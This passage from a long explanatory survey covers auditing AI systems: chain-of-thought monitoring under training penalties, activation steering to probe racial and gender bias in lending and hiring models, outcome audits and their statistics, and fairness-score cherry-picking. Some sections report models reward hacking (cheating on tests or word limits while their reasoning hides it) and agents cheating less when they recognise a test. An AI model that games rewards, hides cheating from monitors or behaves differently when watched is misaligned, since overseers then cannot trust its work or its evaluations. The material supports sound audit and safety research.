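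Yan and Hewitt describe this as a loss of monitorability, but their scores started low and stayed low as cheating increased. The result is still a useful control for the penalty experiments, because pressure from a monitor can't have caused the low scores. If a penalised model's reasoning turns out to be uninformative, researchers can't attribute this to the penalty without training another model on the same task with no penalty. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison, and their unpenalised agent became more explicit about cheating over time. The type of cheat may explain the difference, since an agent has to plan how to get around a set of tests but can exceed a word limit without planning to.

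When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers, the reasoning of two of the three models became even less revealing, so contradictory instructions are not the whole explanation either. The third model became easier to monitor because it listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer would follow.

The researchers made the reasoning more informative by telling the model what it was being rewarded for. A language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring responses from an earlier training run and wrote a description of the reward. The researchers then trained a new model with this description added to half of the prompts. The share of cheats that the monitor flagged rose from 18 to 85 per cent, while the rate of cheating fell only from 87 to 79 per cent. The description therefore helped mainly by making cheating easier to detect. False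 alarms also increased, particularly for models trained with the correct reward on the answer-comparison task.

### Larger models and subtler misconduct

These researchers could rerun the same training with one condition changed and count the cheating separately, so they have good evidence about causes. It is less clear whether the same settings would work for a commercial model, because Wong and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters and many of the other experiments used models with 8 billion.

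Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong limit on drift is practical for the most capable models, since developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. But their lie detectors became more accurate as models grew, so it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of commercial models during RL. This seems to have done little harm, but the training was not designed to compare different penalties or limits on drift. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor.

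Subtle misconduct is harder to study at any scale. The researchers knew the loophole in each task and could count how often a model used it, for example with hidden tests or a doctor's reference answer. A developer worried about slightly slanted advice, or about a security flaw that looks like an honest mistake, may have no way to count how often either occurs.

Training can weaken a monitor even when the model never cheats. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, a probe with a low threshold prevented cheating throughout, and nothing in the model's responses looked wrong. But the model's activations had shifted, and the probe's recall on a collection of known cheats had dropped from 89 to 48 per cent. The researchers could not have measured this drop without that collection.

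## Measurements inside models whose outputs look fair

A language model can approve Black and white mortgage applicants at the same rate even though its activations differ with the applicant's name. A paired test misses this difference because it compares only the decisions. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can measure the difference and use activation steering to test whether it affects decisions. They have done so with models acting as mortgage underwriters, recruiters and judges. Some found racial information that had no effect on ordinary decisions, while others found bias in a model that had stopped representing race.

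### How activation steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word and passes an updated list to the next layer. The final layer's list determines the probability of each possible next word.

To find out how a layer represents race, researchers give the model many pairs of texts that differ only in a name. They subtract the activations for the white name from those for the Black name, then average the results. This gives a direction that leads from the typical white-name activations to the typical Black-name ones. To steer the model, they add a multiple of this average difference while the model processes an application:

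new activations = old activations + α × average difference.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging 2.0 and 5.0 for white names and 2.1 and 4.8 for Black names. The average differences are 0.1 and −0.2. If α is 1, a typical white-name application gets the activations it would have had with a Black name. If α is 10, both activations become 3.0, which may be unlike anything a real application produces.

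Probes often find features that have no causal effect on a model's output, as *Line of Sight* (2025) points out, so researchers also steer the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of steering evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Successful steering shows that changing a layer changes decisions under the conditions tested, but not that the model normally reaches its decisions that way, or that a particular applicant would have got a different answer if the model had not represented race.

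### Equal approvals, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England ran their paired test of names on Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. They used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, and the model could answer only "approve" or "deny".

The model approved 27.27 per cent of applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one, a difference well within chance. The margins of its decisions did not differ significantly by race either. It approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so it was not deciding at random.

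The model's activations for Black and white names differed more than its outputs did. The length of the average difference in activations rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race, learns to ignore it, and removes most of it at the end as a "fail-safe".

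Part of that pattern may reflect changes in the overall size of the activations. The average racial difference was about 1 per cent of that size both at layer 24, where the difference began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Between those layers, the difference seems to have grown mostly because all the activations did. Gemma also rescales its activations just before producing an answer, which could account for some of the drop at the end.

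The difference seems to reflect race, or something else the names signal along with race, such as social class. The average difference was much smaller when both names in a pair came from the same racial group, even after adjusting for the overall size of the activations.

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model on 100 pairs, in which it had approved 32 of the applicants with white names. Pushing those 32 towards the Black average had little effect in the early and late layers, but in layers 18 to 24 the strongest push (α = 40) turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Pushing rejected applicants with Black names the other way, towards the white average, produced few approvals.

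They also took the average difference from the late layers, where steering had failed, and added it at layer 24. With α at only 10, the difference from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals. This suggests that the late layers still carry information that can affect a decision, but that the model no longer responds to it there. However, the difference from layer 46 is a much longer vector than the one from layer 24, so an α of 10 was not necessarily a smaller change.

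### What a fortyfold push can prove

Steering with α = 1 roughly imitates a change of name, and the paired test had already shown that changing the name hardly affects approvals. The reversals came from steering up to 40 times as strong. If the average difference is 1 per cent of the size of the activations, steering at 40 times that strength changes them by about 40 per cent, which is more than any applicant's name does.

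Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering works by recreating a state that the model would normally reach. In one task, they showed a Llama model examples of English words paired with shuffled Spanish translations. They built a steering vector that made the model translate correctly anyway. They did the same with a Qwen model that had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense.

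Both vectors worked, but they were 26 times (Llama) and 77 times (Qwen) as long as the typical difference between the model's activations after shuffled examples and after correct ones. At full length, they achieved 82 per cent (Llama) and 54 per cent (Qwen) of the improvement that came from copying in the correct activations at every later layer. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the length of that typical difference, the vectors achieved less than 2 per cent. In Qwen, equally long vectors in other directions, including one built for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one.

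The same researchers also describe what stronger evidence looks like. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. Then they changed the position stored in the activations without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited position 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after a random edit of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. These results are good evidence that the model was using the stored value. Nobody can run quite the same test on race in a mortgage decision, because no rule specifies what a model that was using race should do next.

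Strong steering can also disrupt a model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that it moves activations outside the range that later layers were trained to handle, which leads to incoherent output. Tripathy and Buckmann saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. The model treated the two groups equally and its activations differed by race, but steering did not reliably reverse its decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the two permitted answers had a combined probability below one half.

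Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions that steering could reverse, but the asymmetry went the other way. Steering worked best when it pushed applicants with Black names towards the white average. This is hard to interpret as hidden prejudice against Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann think each model suppresses racial information in its own way. Alternatively, a big enough push in some directions may cause rejections for reasons that have little to do with race.

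The comparison with same-race names makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Average differences from same-race pairs reversed far fewer approvals, but they were also shorter vectors, so multiplying them by the same α gives a weaker intervention. A fairer comparison would first scale the vectors to the same length, as Shih and colleagues did.

Tripathy and Buckmann also used a sparse autoencoder to look for individual features that represented race. This tool breaks activations down into thousands of simpler components that people can often interpret. They found no individual feature for race. Race may be spread across many components, or the tool may have been too coarse to isolate it.

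The study can't show that fairness training produced this combination of equal decisions and unequal activations. The version of Gemma without that training approved every application, so there was no fair or unfair policy to compare. Research on gender suggests that such associations form earlier. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traced them to pretraining, the first stage of training, in models that process images. It also found that alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably, amplified them. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) found that alignment reduced the gender bias in models' outputs but not in their activations.

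### A model that stopped representing race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case where not representing race seems to make a model less safe, which suggests that unused racial information is not the main danger. The paper compares two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with alignment training and one without.

The researchers tested each version with explicit and implicit questions. In the explicit questions, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver", which a fair model should almost never do. In the implicit questions, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", without mentioning race. A fair model should pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

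| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit bias (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment therefore reduced the bias that is easiest to notice and increased implicit bias. Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was interpreting "black" and "white" as colours, so it did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. Two variations of the prompt support this. Implicit bias stayed about the same, at 93.6 per cent, when the prompt said that the words were colours. It dropped to 38.5 per cent, a slight bias in the other direction, when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the words.

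They looked for the cause in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit task into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. Their score was the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". In the aligned model, the score was 0.188, almost the same as for words the prompt had labeled as colors (0.189). With names, it was −0.345, so the model could still represent race when the context made it obvious. In the unaligned model, the score was close to zero, so the activations fit both meanings about equally.

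The researchers then restored the racial meaning of "black" and "white" in the aligned model by replacing its activations for those words with activations from a phrase that was clearly about race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The replacement worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. Training the model to treat the words as racial terms worked better, reducing implicit bias to 42.4 per cent. When the researchers limited this training to the early layers, explicit bias fell too, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. Training all the layers made the model fail to give a clear answer to 16.8 per cent of questions on a standard bias test, up from 0.7 per cent.

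This is better causal evidence than a fortyfold push, because the replacement activations came from the model's own processing of an ordinary phrase. But the explanation is less certain for the 70B model, where alignment worked very well on explicit questions. The aligned 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of those questions, so any safeguards that the idea of race triggered in it can't have been very effective.

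It is also debatable whether pairing "black" with "guilty" is racial bias if the model is processing "black" as a colour. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly take as racial. That makes sense for text that people will read, but it matters less for a mortgage application, where the applicant's name is a much clearer signal of race. In their test, using names removed the bias against Black people.

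Gemma represented race, but race did not affect its approvals. The aligned Llama produced more biased associations when it did not represent race. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a model is fair just by checking whether race is readable from its activations.

### Steering as an audit

Steering might still help auditors find biases that their paired tests miss. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used it this way on simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. They removed any explicit statement of gender or race from the text, moved the activations to a neutral point, and then pushed them in small steps in both directions, for example towards masculine and towards feminine. They scaled the pushes to the range the model showed on ordinary sentences about men and women, which made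 the intervention much gentler than the one in the mortgage study. The slope of a line fitted to the results measures how sensitive the decision is to gender.

In the credit task, Llama-3.1-8B seemed almost fair when Cyberey and colleagues changed only the stated gender, with a gap of less than 1 percentage point. Steering showed a sensitivity of about 5 points, with men judged bad risks more often. To check whether this reflected a real risk of bias, the researchers ran another test without steering, replacing the stated gender with a first name. With names used almost exclusively by one sex, the gap rose to 4.26 points.

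| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

A negative number means that the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. The steering scores are slopes, so they are only roughly comparable with the gaps in the other columns. Even so, steering identified the models with the largest and smallest gaps on the name test, and the test with stated gender did not. Four models are too few to prove that this holds in general. Llama's name gap shrank to 1.26 points when the researchers included names slightly less strongly associated with one gender, so the gap may affect only some applicants.

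The results for race are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often than speakers of standard English. Steering towards the Black end of the scale gave a sensitivity of nearly 20 points, but the sensitivity was under 5 points when Cyberey and colleagues built the race vector from a different collection of texts. When they stated the defendant's race, all four models they tested convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. The earlier dialect studies found similar reversals between dialect and stated race. A steering vector for race depends on the texts used to build it, so an auditor has to decide which texts best represent the people the model will judge.

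On admissions and medical questions, where ordinary tests showed little difference between groups, steering mostly gave low bias scores too. It also left the influence of credit history, savings and other legitimate factors almost unchanged, which suggests that it was not just disrupting the model.

Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that ten models had systematic preferences among demographic groups, hidden by refusals that standard tests would count as fair. Still, a model is right to refuse to say which nationality is most likely to commit fraud, and its refusal does not harm anyone.

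### Editing race out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used activations to remove a bias that was already visible in models' decisions. The models had begun to favor Black and female candidates when the researchers made their hiring prompts more realistic. Mistral's racial gap, for example, had risen from 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, with no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

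Their remedy sets every candidate to the same point on the race and gender directions. Let **v** be the activations at some layer, **u** the race direction (scaled to length 1), and *b* the midpoint between the two racial groups' averages along that direction. The edited activations are

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**.

The product **v** · **u** measures how far the activations lie along the race direction. If white candidates average 4 and Black candidates average 6, the edit sets everyone's value to 5 and leaves other directions unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and position in the text. They tested it on four open models because it requires access to the activations.

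The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The researchers had calculated the directions from short artificial scenarios, not from the résumés, but the edit also worked on the anonymous résumés with college affiliations. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two sizes of Gemma-3. A cruder edit, which set the race component to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. How well such edits work may also depend on the method and the models. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), removed about half of the bias in two smaller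 models and did not transfer well to differently worded prompts.

In the mortgage experiment, pushing Gemma's activations showed that racial information could change a decision if someone made the signal large enough. The hiring experiment provides good evidence that the models were actually using the information, because neutralising their activations shrank an existing gap.

### Does unused information leave the policy unchanged?

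If a policy is defined by its decisions, race made almost no difference to Gemma's policy on the mortgage applications tested. An applicant with a Black name was about as likely to get a loan as an otherwise identical applicant with a white name, regardless of the activations in layer 46. On this view, calling the model biased because of its activations is like calling a loan officer biased for noticing a name. A model also needs some representation of race to understand, for instance, a complaint about discrimination. The aligned Llama shows that a model can produce more biased associations when it doesn't represent race.

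The counterargument is that a model's instructions and parameters eventually change. A bank may rewrite the prompt next month or train the model further on its own records. Karvonen and Marks found that ordinary prompt changes were enough to produce bias. When the prompt included a description of the company and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought bias back. Gemma-3-12B, the mortgage model, was among the open models that became biased in realistic hiring prompts.

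Tripathy and Buckmann searched for instructions that would make Gemma unfair without mentioning race. The most effective instructions from four searches produced approval gaps of about 2 to 28 percentage points on new applicants, all in favour of white names. A small amount of further training designed to create a racial gap also produced one. These results show that the fairness was fragile, but they don't show that the stored racial difference was the cause, because a model that can read names can probably learn to favour any set of them. A useful comparison would test whether a gap between two groups of white names is just as easy to create.

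Of these two risks, a new prompt and further training, only the second changes the model's policy. A model's input includes its instructions, so a new prompt shows how the existing policy treats an untested case. A fair result from before further training is little evidence of how the model behaves afterwards. A bank that has run 1,500 paired applications can therefore claim equal treatment for that model with that prompt, but not for the model in general.

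Measuring activations would add most to such a test if it predicted which models will become unfair, and in which direction. The credit results from Cyberey and colleagues are encouraging on the first point, but the evidence on direction is worse. Steering Gemma's activations on mortgage applications towards the average for Black applicants led to rejections, but the same model favoured Black candidates in realistic hiring prompts. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but an auditor who relied on the steering result would have wrongly expected the model to disadvantage Black candidates in hiring.

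Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require companies to show that adding demographic differences to a model's activations does not systematically alter its decisions. A regulator would have to specify how large a push (α) the model must withstand. The test would largely repeat a paired test of names if α were 1, and at 40 a model might fail because the push had disrupted it. The range that Cyberey and colleagues used, based on how strongly ordinary text signals gender or race, would be more defensible. A model could also pass by not representing race at all, so the regulator would still need to test its decisions directly.

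## Audits of outcomes: how they work and where they fail

An auditor who tests a system's decisions directly must choose what to compare, and each comparison requires different data. Comparing approval rates requires only a record of who applied, which group each person belongs to and what the system decided. Checking whether a bank turned away people who would have repaid requires knowing how loans it never made would have turned out. Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if it covers too few cases, or if the developer tried dozens of models and submitted the one that happened to look fair.

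### Four kinds of audit

A selection rate is the share of a group that gets the job, loan or interview. US employment regulators have long compared these rates using the four-fifths rule, which treats a rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 74 per cent of the white applicants' rate, so the system fails the four-fifths test.

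Raghavan and Kim object to using the four-fifths rule to measure fairness in algorithms, partly because it is not a legal rule. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. A system that approves 99 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another passes if the auditor counts approvals, although it rejects the second group ten times as often.

An auditor can compare what later happened to people with equal scores. Using this method, researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score from a health-care algorithm. The auditor needs the scores, each person's group and a measure of the outcome that doesn't come from the system.

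A paired test needs only realistic cases and permission to run the system, not records of real people. But it detects only the effects of the features the auditor changes. For example, a test that changes only applicants' names can miss a model that rejects most applicants from one postcode.

For AI agents, the auditor inspects the finished work. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program that miscalculates overtime, and gives it five tests to check its code. The auditor keeps twenty more tests on a separate machine, copies the finished code there and runs them. The agent has no access to those tests, so it can't edit them or write code that just returns the expected answers. OpenAI's method of undoing an agent's changes to the tests would catch the edits but not code that just returns the expected answers. The auditor should also compare the company's other files before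 and after the run, in case the agent deleted last year's payroll records.

| Audit | Data it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Decisions and each person's group | Differences in qualifications between groups |
| Later results at equal scores | Scores, groups and independent outcomes | People whose outcomes nobody observed |
| Paired test | Access to the system and realistic cases | Features that the auditor did not vary |
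| Hidden tests of an agent's work | A definition of success and a secure copy of the tests | Damage that the tests do not cover |

These audits can disagree about the same system. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, stresses that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness. It recommends choosing tests by moral reasoning and knowledge of the field, not by convenience.

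### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a hiring model selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 24 per cent of Black applicants, exactly four-fifths as many. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, with a test that gives a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when the true rates are equal. The number of applicants needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855.

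The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap takes many more people. Telling 30 per cent from 27 takes about 3,550 people per group. The auditor needs about 6,700 per group for a job so competitive that the rates are 5 and 4 per cent, a ratio of four-fifths.

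The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. If a model selects both groups at a true rate of 30 per cent and the auditor samples 100 people from each, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 30 per cent of the time. With 855 people from each, this happens about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Paired tests can need much smaller samples because both versions of an application have the same qualifications. Suppose changing the name flips the decision in 8 per cent of pairs, 7 per cent against the Black applicant and 1 per cent against the white applicant. The net gap is again 6 points, but about 170 pairs are enough to detect it. If the model is inconsistent, the auditor needs more pairs, about 430 if 13 per cent flip one way and 7 per cent the other.

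Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, summarises a study in which Prasanna Tambe and others used both methods on language models. Ratios of selection rates showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers then changed only names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women and minority candidates received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by a few percentage points. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or left out the transcripts.

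Rare failures are harder to find than small gaps. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it completes 3,000 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so 3,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that fails at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

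A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in an audit of 3,000 runs. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about 3 million runs with no detected failures. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the hidden tests catch only half of failures, 3,000 clean runs put the upper bound on the true rate at about 0.2 per cent.

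Auditors can set a tighter bound on failures if they know where failures are likely. Suppose an agent behaves worst when its tools break, which happens in 1 per cent of real tasks. If the auditor breaks the tools in all 3,000 runs and sees no failures, the bound on failures of this kind is 0.1 per cent of 1 per cent, or about one in 100,000 tasks. The runs give no such bound for the other 99 per cent of tasks.

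### Missing groups and missing outcomes

Many employers don't know the race or sex of every applicant. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied 116 bias audits published under a New York City hiring law and found that 83 per cent lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

They calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants did not give their race. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

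*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

If the tool selected 50 of 200 applicants known to be Black, or 25 per cent, and the highest group's rate is 30 per cent, the reported ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 17 to 50 per cent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.56 to 1.67.

Under this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still high enough to make many of the passes doubtful.

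The most direct remedy is to collect the data and restrict its use. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. The United States may be moving towards collecting less of this data. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) proposed to end the demographic reports it requires from employers. New York's audit law takes its racial categories from one of those reports.

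Auditors can also estimate race from names and addresses, as Meta does, or use an "unsupervised" tool, which looks for unequal treatment without group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tried such a tool on an algorithm used by DUO, a Dutch public agency. These tools can find a set of people whom a system treats unusually, but somebody still has to work out who they are and whether the treatment is justified.

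Outcome audits also lack data on how the people a model rejects would have done. If a model wrongly rejects good borrowers from one group, the bank never finds out that they would have repaid, just as an employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and it would need to make enough of them in each group for a useful comparison.

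### Equal standards with unequal results

Even complete data can mislead an auditor who compares averages. One common test compares default rates across groups of borrowers whom a bank approved. If one group defaults less often, the bank may have held that group to a stricter standard and accepted only its safest applicants.

In the following invented example, each group has 1,000 applicants, and the bank can estimate everyone's risk of default perfectly.

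| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 200 |
| 6% | 200 | 600 |
| 9% | 100 | 200 |

The bank approves everyone whose risk is below 10 per cent, so it approves all 2,000. On average, 3.5 per cent of group A and 5.8 per cent of group B will default. An auditor who relied on these averages would conclude that the bank was more lenient towards group B, although it used the same cut-off for everyone.

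Now suppose the bank starts rejecting members of group B whose risk is above 7 per cent, but keeps the old cut-off for group A. This discriminates against the 200 people in group B with a 9 per cent risk. The default rate among group B's approved borrowers drops to 5 per cent, which is still higher than group A's 3.5 per cent. Judged by these averages, the bank still appears more lenient towards group B, even though it now holds that group to a stricter cut-off.

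Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. A bank's lending standard shows in the applicants it only just approves, but the average also includes applicants who were never in doubt. The remedy is to compare people near the cut-off. In the example, the riskiest approved borrowers have a 9 per cent risk in group A and a 6 per cent risk in group B, which reveals the double standard. Real auditors have to estimate risk, and few applicants may be near the cut-off, so this method needs much more data than comparing averages.

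Selection rates have the same weakness. A bank that rejected everyone with a risk above 5 per cent would apply one standard to all applicants, yet it would approve 70 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.29. People can reasonably want a lender to reduce that inequality, but the ratio isn't evidence that the lender treated two equally risky applicants differently.

### Choosing the model that passes

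A developer can train many models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat men and women. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) warns that picking the one with the best fairness score can produce a misleading result, even if nobody intends to cheat. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that reaches statistical significance.

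Part of the problem is luck. A developer might have 20 models that all select 30 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of another, a true gap of 6 points. If the developer tests each model on a fresh sample of 855 people per group, the measured gaps will vary around 6 points with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the smallest of the 20 will be about 2 points on average. A developer who deploys the model with the smallest measured gap could honestly report a gap of 2 points when the true gap is 6.

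Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The last column of the table shows the split on which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did best.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the chosen division |
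|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was the least fair of the four on average, by a factor of about two, but it looked the fairest on that division. In a dataset of German credit applications, its average gap was 9.2 per cent and its smallest was 0.8 per cent. A regulator who saw only the best result would have no reason to doubt it.

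An honest firm can have good reason to search for a fairer model, because the same variation between models lets it reduce a disparity with little loss of accuracy. Some legal scholars think firms should have to search. It is hard to know when a firm has searched enough, and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure a firm can use to show that its search was sufficient.

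The simplest safeguard is to withhold the final test data from the developer and allow only one test on it. Black and colleagues also recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a multiverse analysis, which reports the results across many plausible design choices instead of one. Any of these would have exposed the logistic regression model, since nine other results would have been reported alongside its best one.

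Developers have even more choices when testing text generators, because they can vary the prompts and the scoring method as well as the model. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) argues that the gap between popular tests and what regulators care about makes these systems particularly vulnerable. For example, a developer may select a model for its fair scores on short questions and then use it to summarize job applications.

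### Models that recognise a test

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Regulators measured the actual exhaust rather than relying on the manufacturer's description of it, and still got the wrong answer. An AI model could behave similarly without anyone programming it to, if it has learned to be more careful when a task looks artificial. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before.

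Suppose an agent cheats on 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. An audit of 3,000 runs would find about 6 cases of cheating instead of 60. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.2 per cent more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the true rate.

This distortion has a mathematical limit. If the best possible classifier can correctly label a share *a* of cases in an equal mix of test cases and real ones, then a model's failure rate on the tests can differ from its rate on real cases by at most 2*a* − 1. With a classifier that is right 55 per cent of the time, the two rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points. This limit is useful for an audit of hiring decisions, but not for rare failures. The rates are guaranteed to be within 0.1 points of each other only if the best classifier is right no more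 than 50.05 per cent of the time. An auditor also can't be sure of having found the best classifier, and the audited model may notice clues that the auditor's classifier misses.

The best remedy is to build tests from real work. An auditor can replay past tasks in a copy of the real system, or check a random sample of the agent's jobs after it finishes them. For decisions about people, an auditor can send invented applications through the ordinary channel, as Agan and Starr did. Audits of existing decision records avoid the problem if the system had no reason to treat those cases as tests. Researchers could also steer a model's activations away from its representation of being tested, but strong steering can disrupt the model in other ways.

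### Versions and populations that nobody audited

Developers often compress a language model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quantization*, the usual method, stores each parameter with fewer digits. A company may audit the original model and release the compressed version without repeating the audit.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, tested compressed versions of several open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and still chose the unbiased answer on multiple-choice tests for stereotypes. But when Ferrara asked them open-ended questions in eight languages, another model classified between 24 and 27 per cent of the answers as containing stereotypes. In one prompt, Ferrara asked for advice about tenants who were behind on rent, some students and some middle-aged, without asking for any generalisation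 about either group.

This is good evidence that multiple-choice tests can miss stereotypes in longer answers, but weaker evidence that compression causes the stereotypes. The rate hardly varied with the level of compression, and the article gives no comparable rate for the uncompressed models. Ferrara also says that whether more compression makes a model more biased depends on which judge scores it.

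Ferrara recommends testing the version that people will use, on open-ended questions in more than one language, and recording its precision, all of which takes little effort. The usual labels may not be enough, because they understated compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases examined. Turning on a model's reasoning mode roughly halved the effect in some model families and did not change it in others, so a developer would have to test that remedy on each model.

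The gap between groups can also widen when the same model is applied to a different population. Black and colleagues trained and tested mortgage models on data from Boston's Suffolk County, then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap between men and women rose from 8.7 to 30.6 per cent for logistic regression and from 1.0 to 5.9 per cent for the random forest. The random forest was the fairest model in the city, but the support vector machine was the fairest outside it, with a gap of 2.7 per cent. Some training methods aim to keep a model fair when the population changes, but they can require data from the new population or reduce accuracy. Repeating the audit on recent decisions is a more dependable check, although it reveals a gap only after the model has been in use for a while.

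### Compulsory audits in New York City

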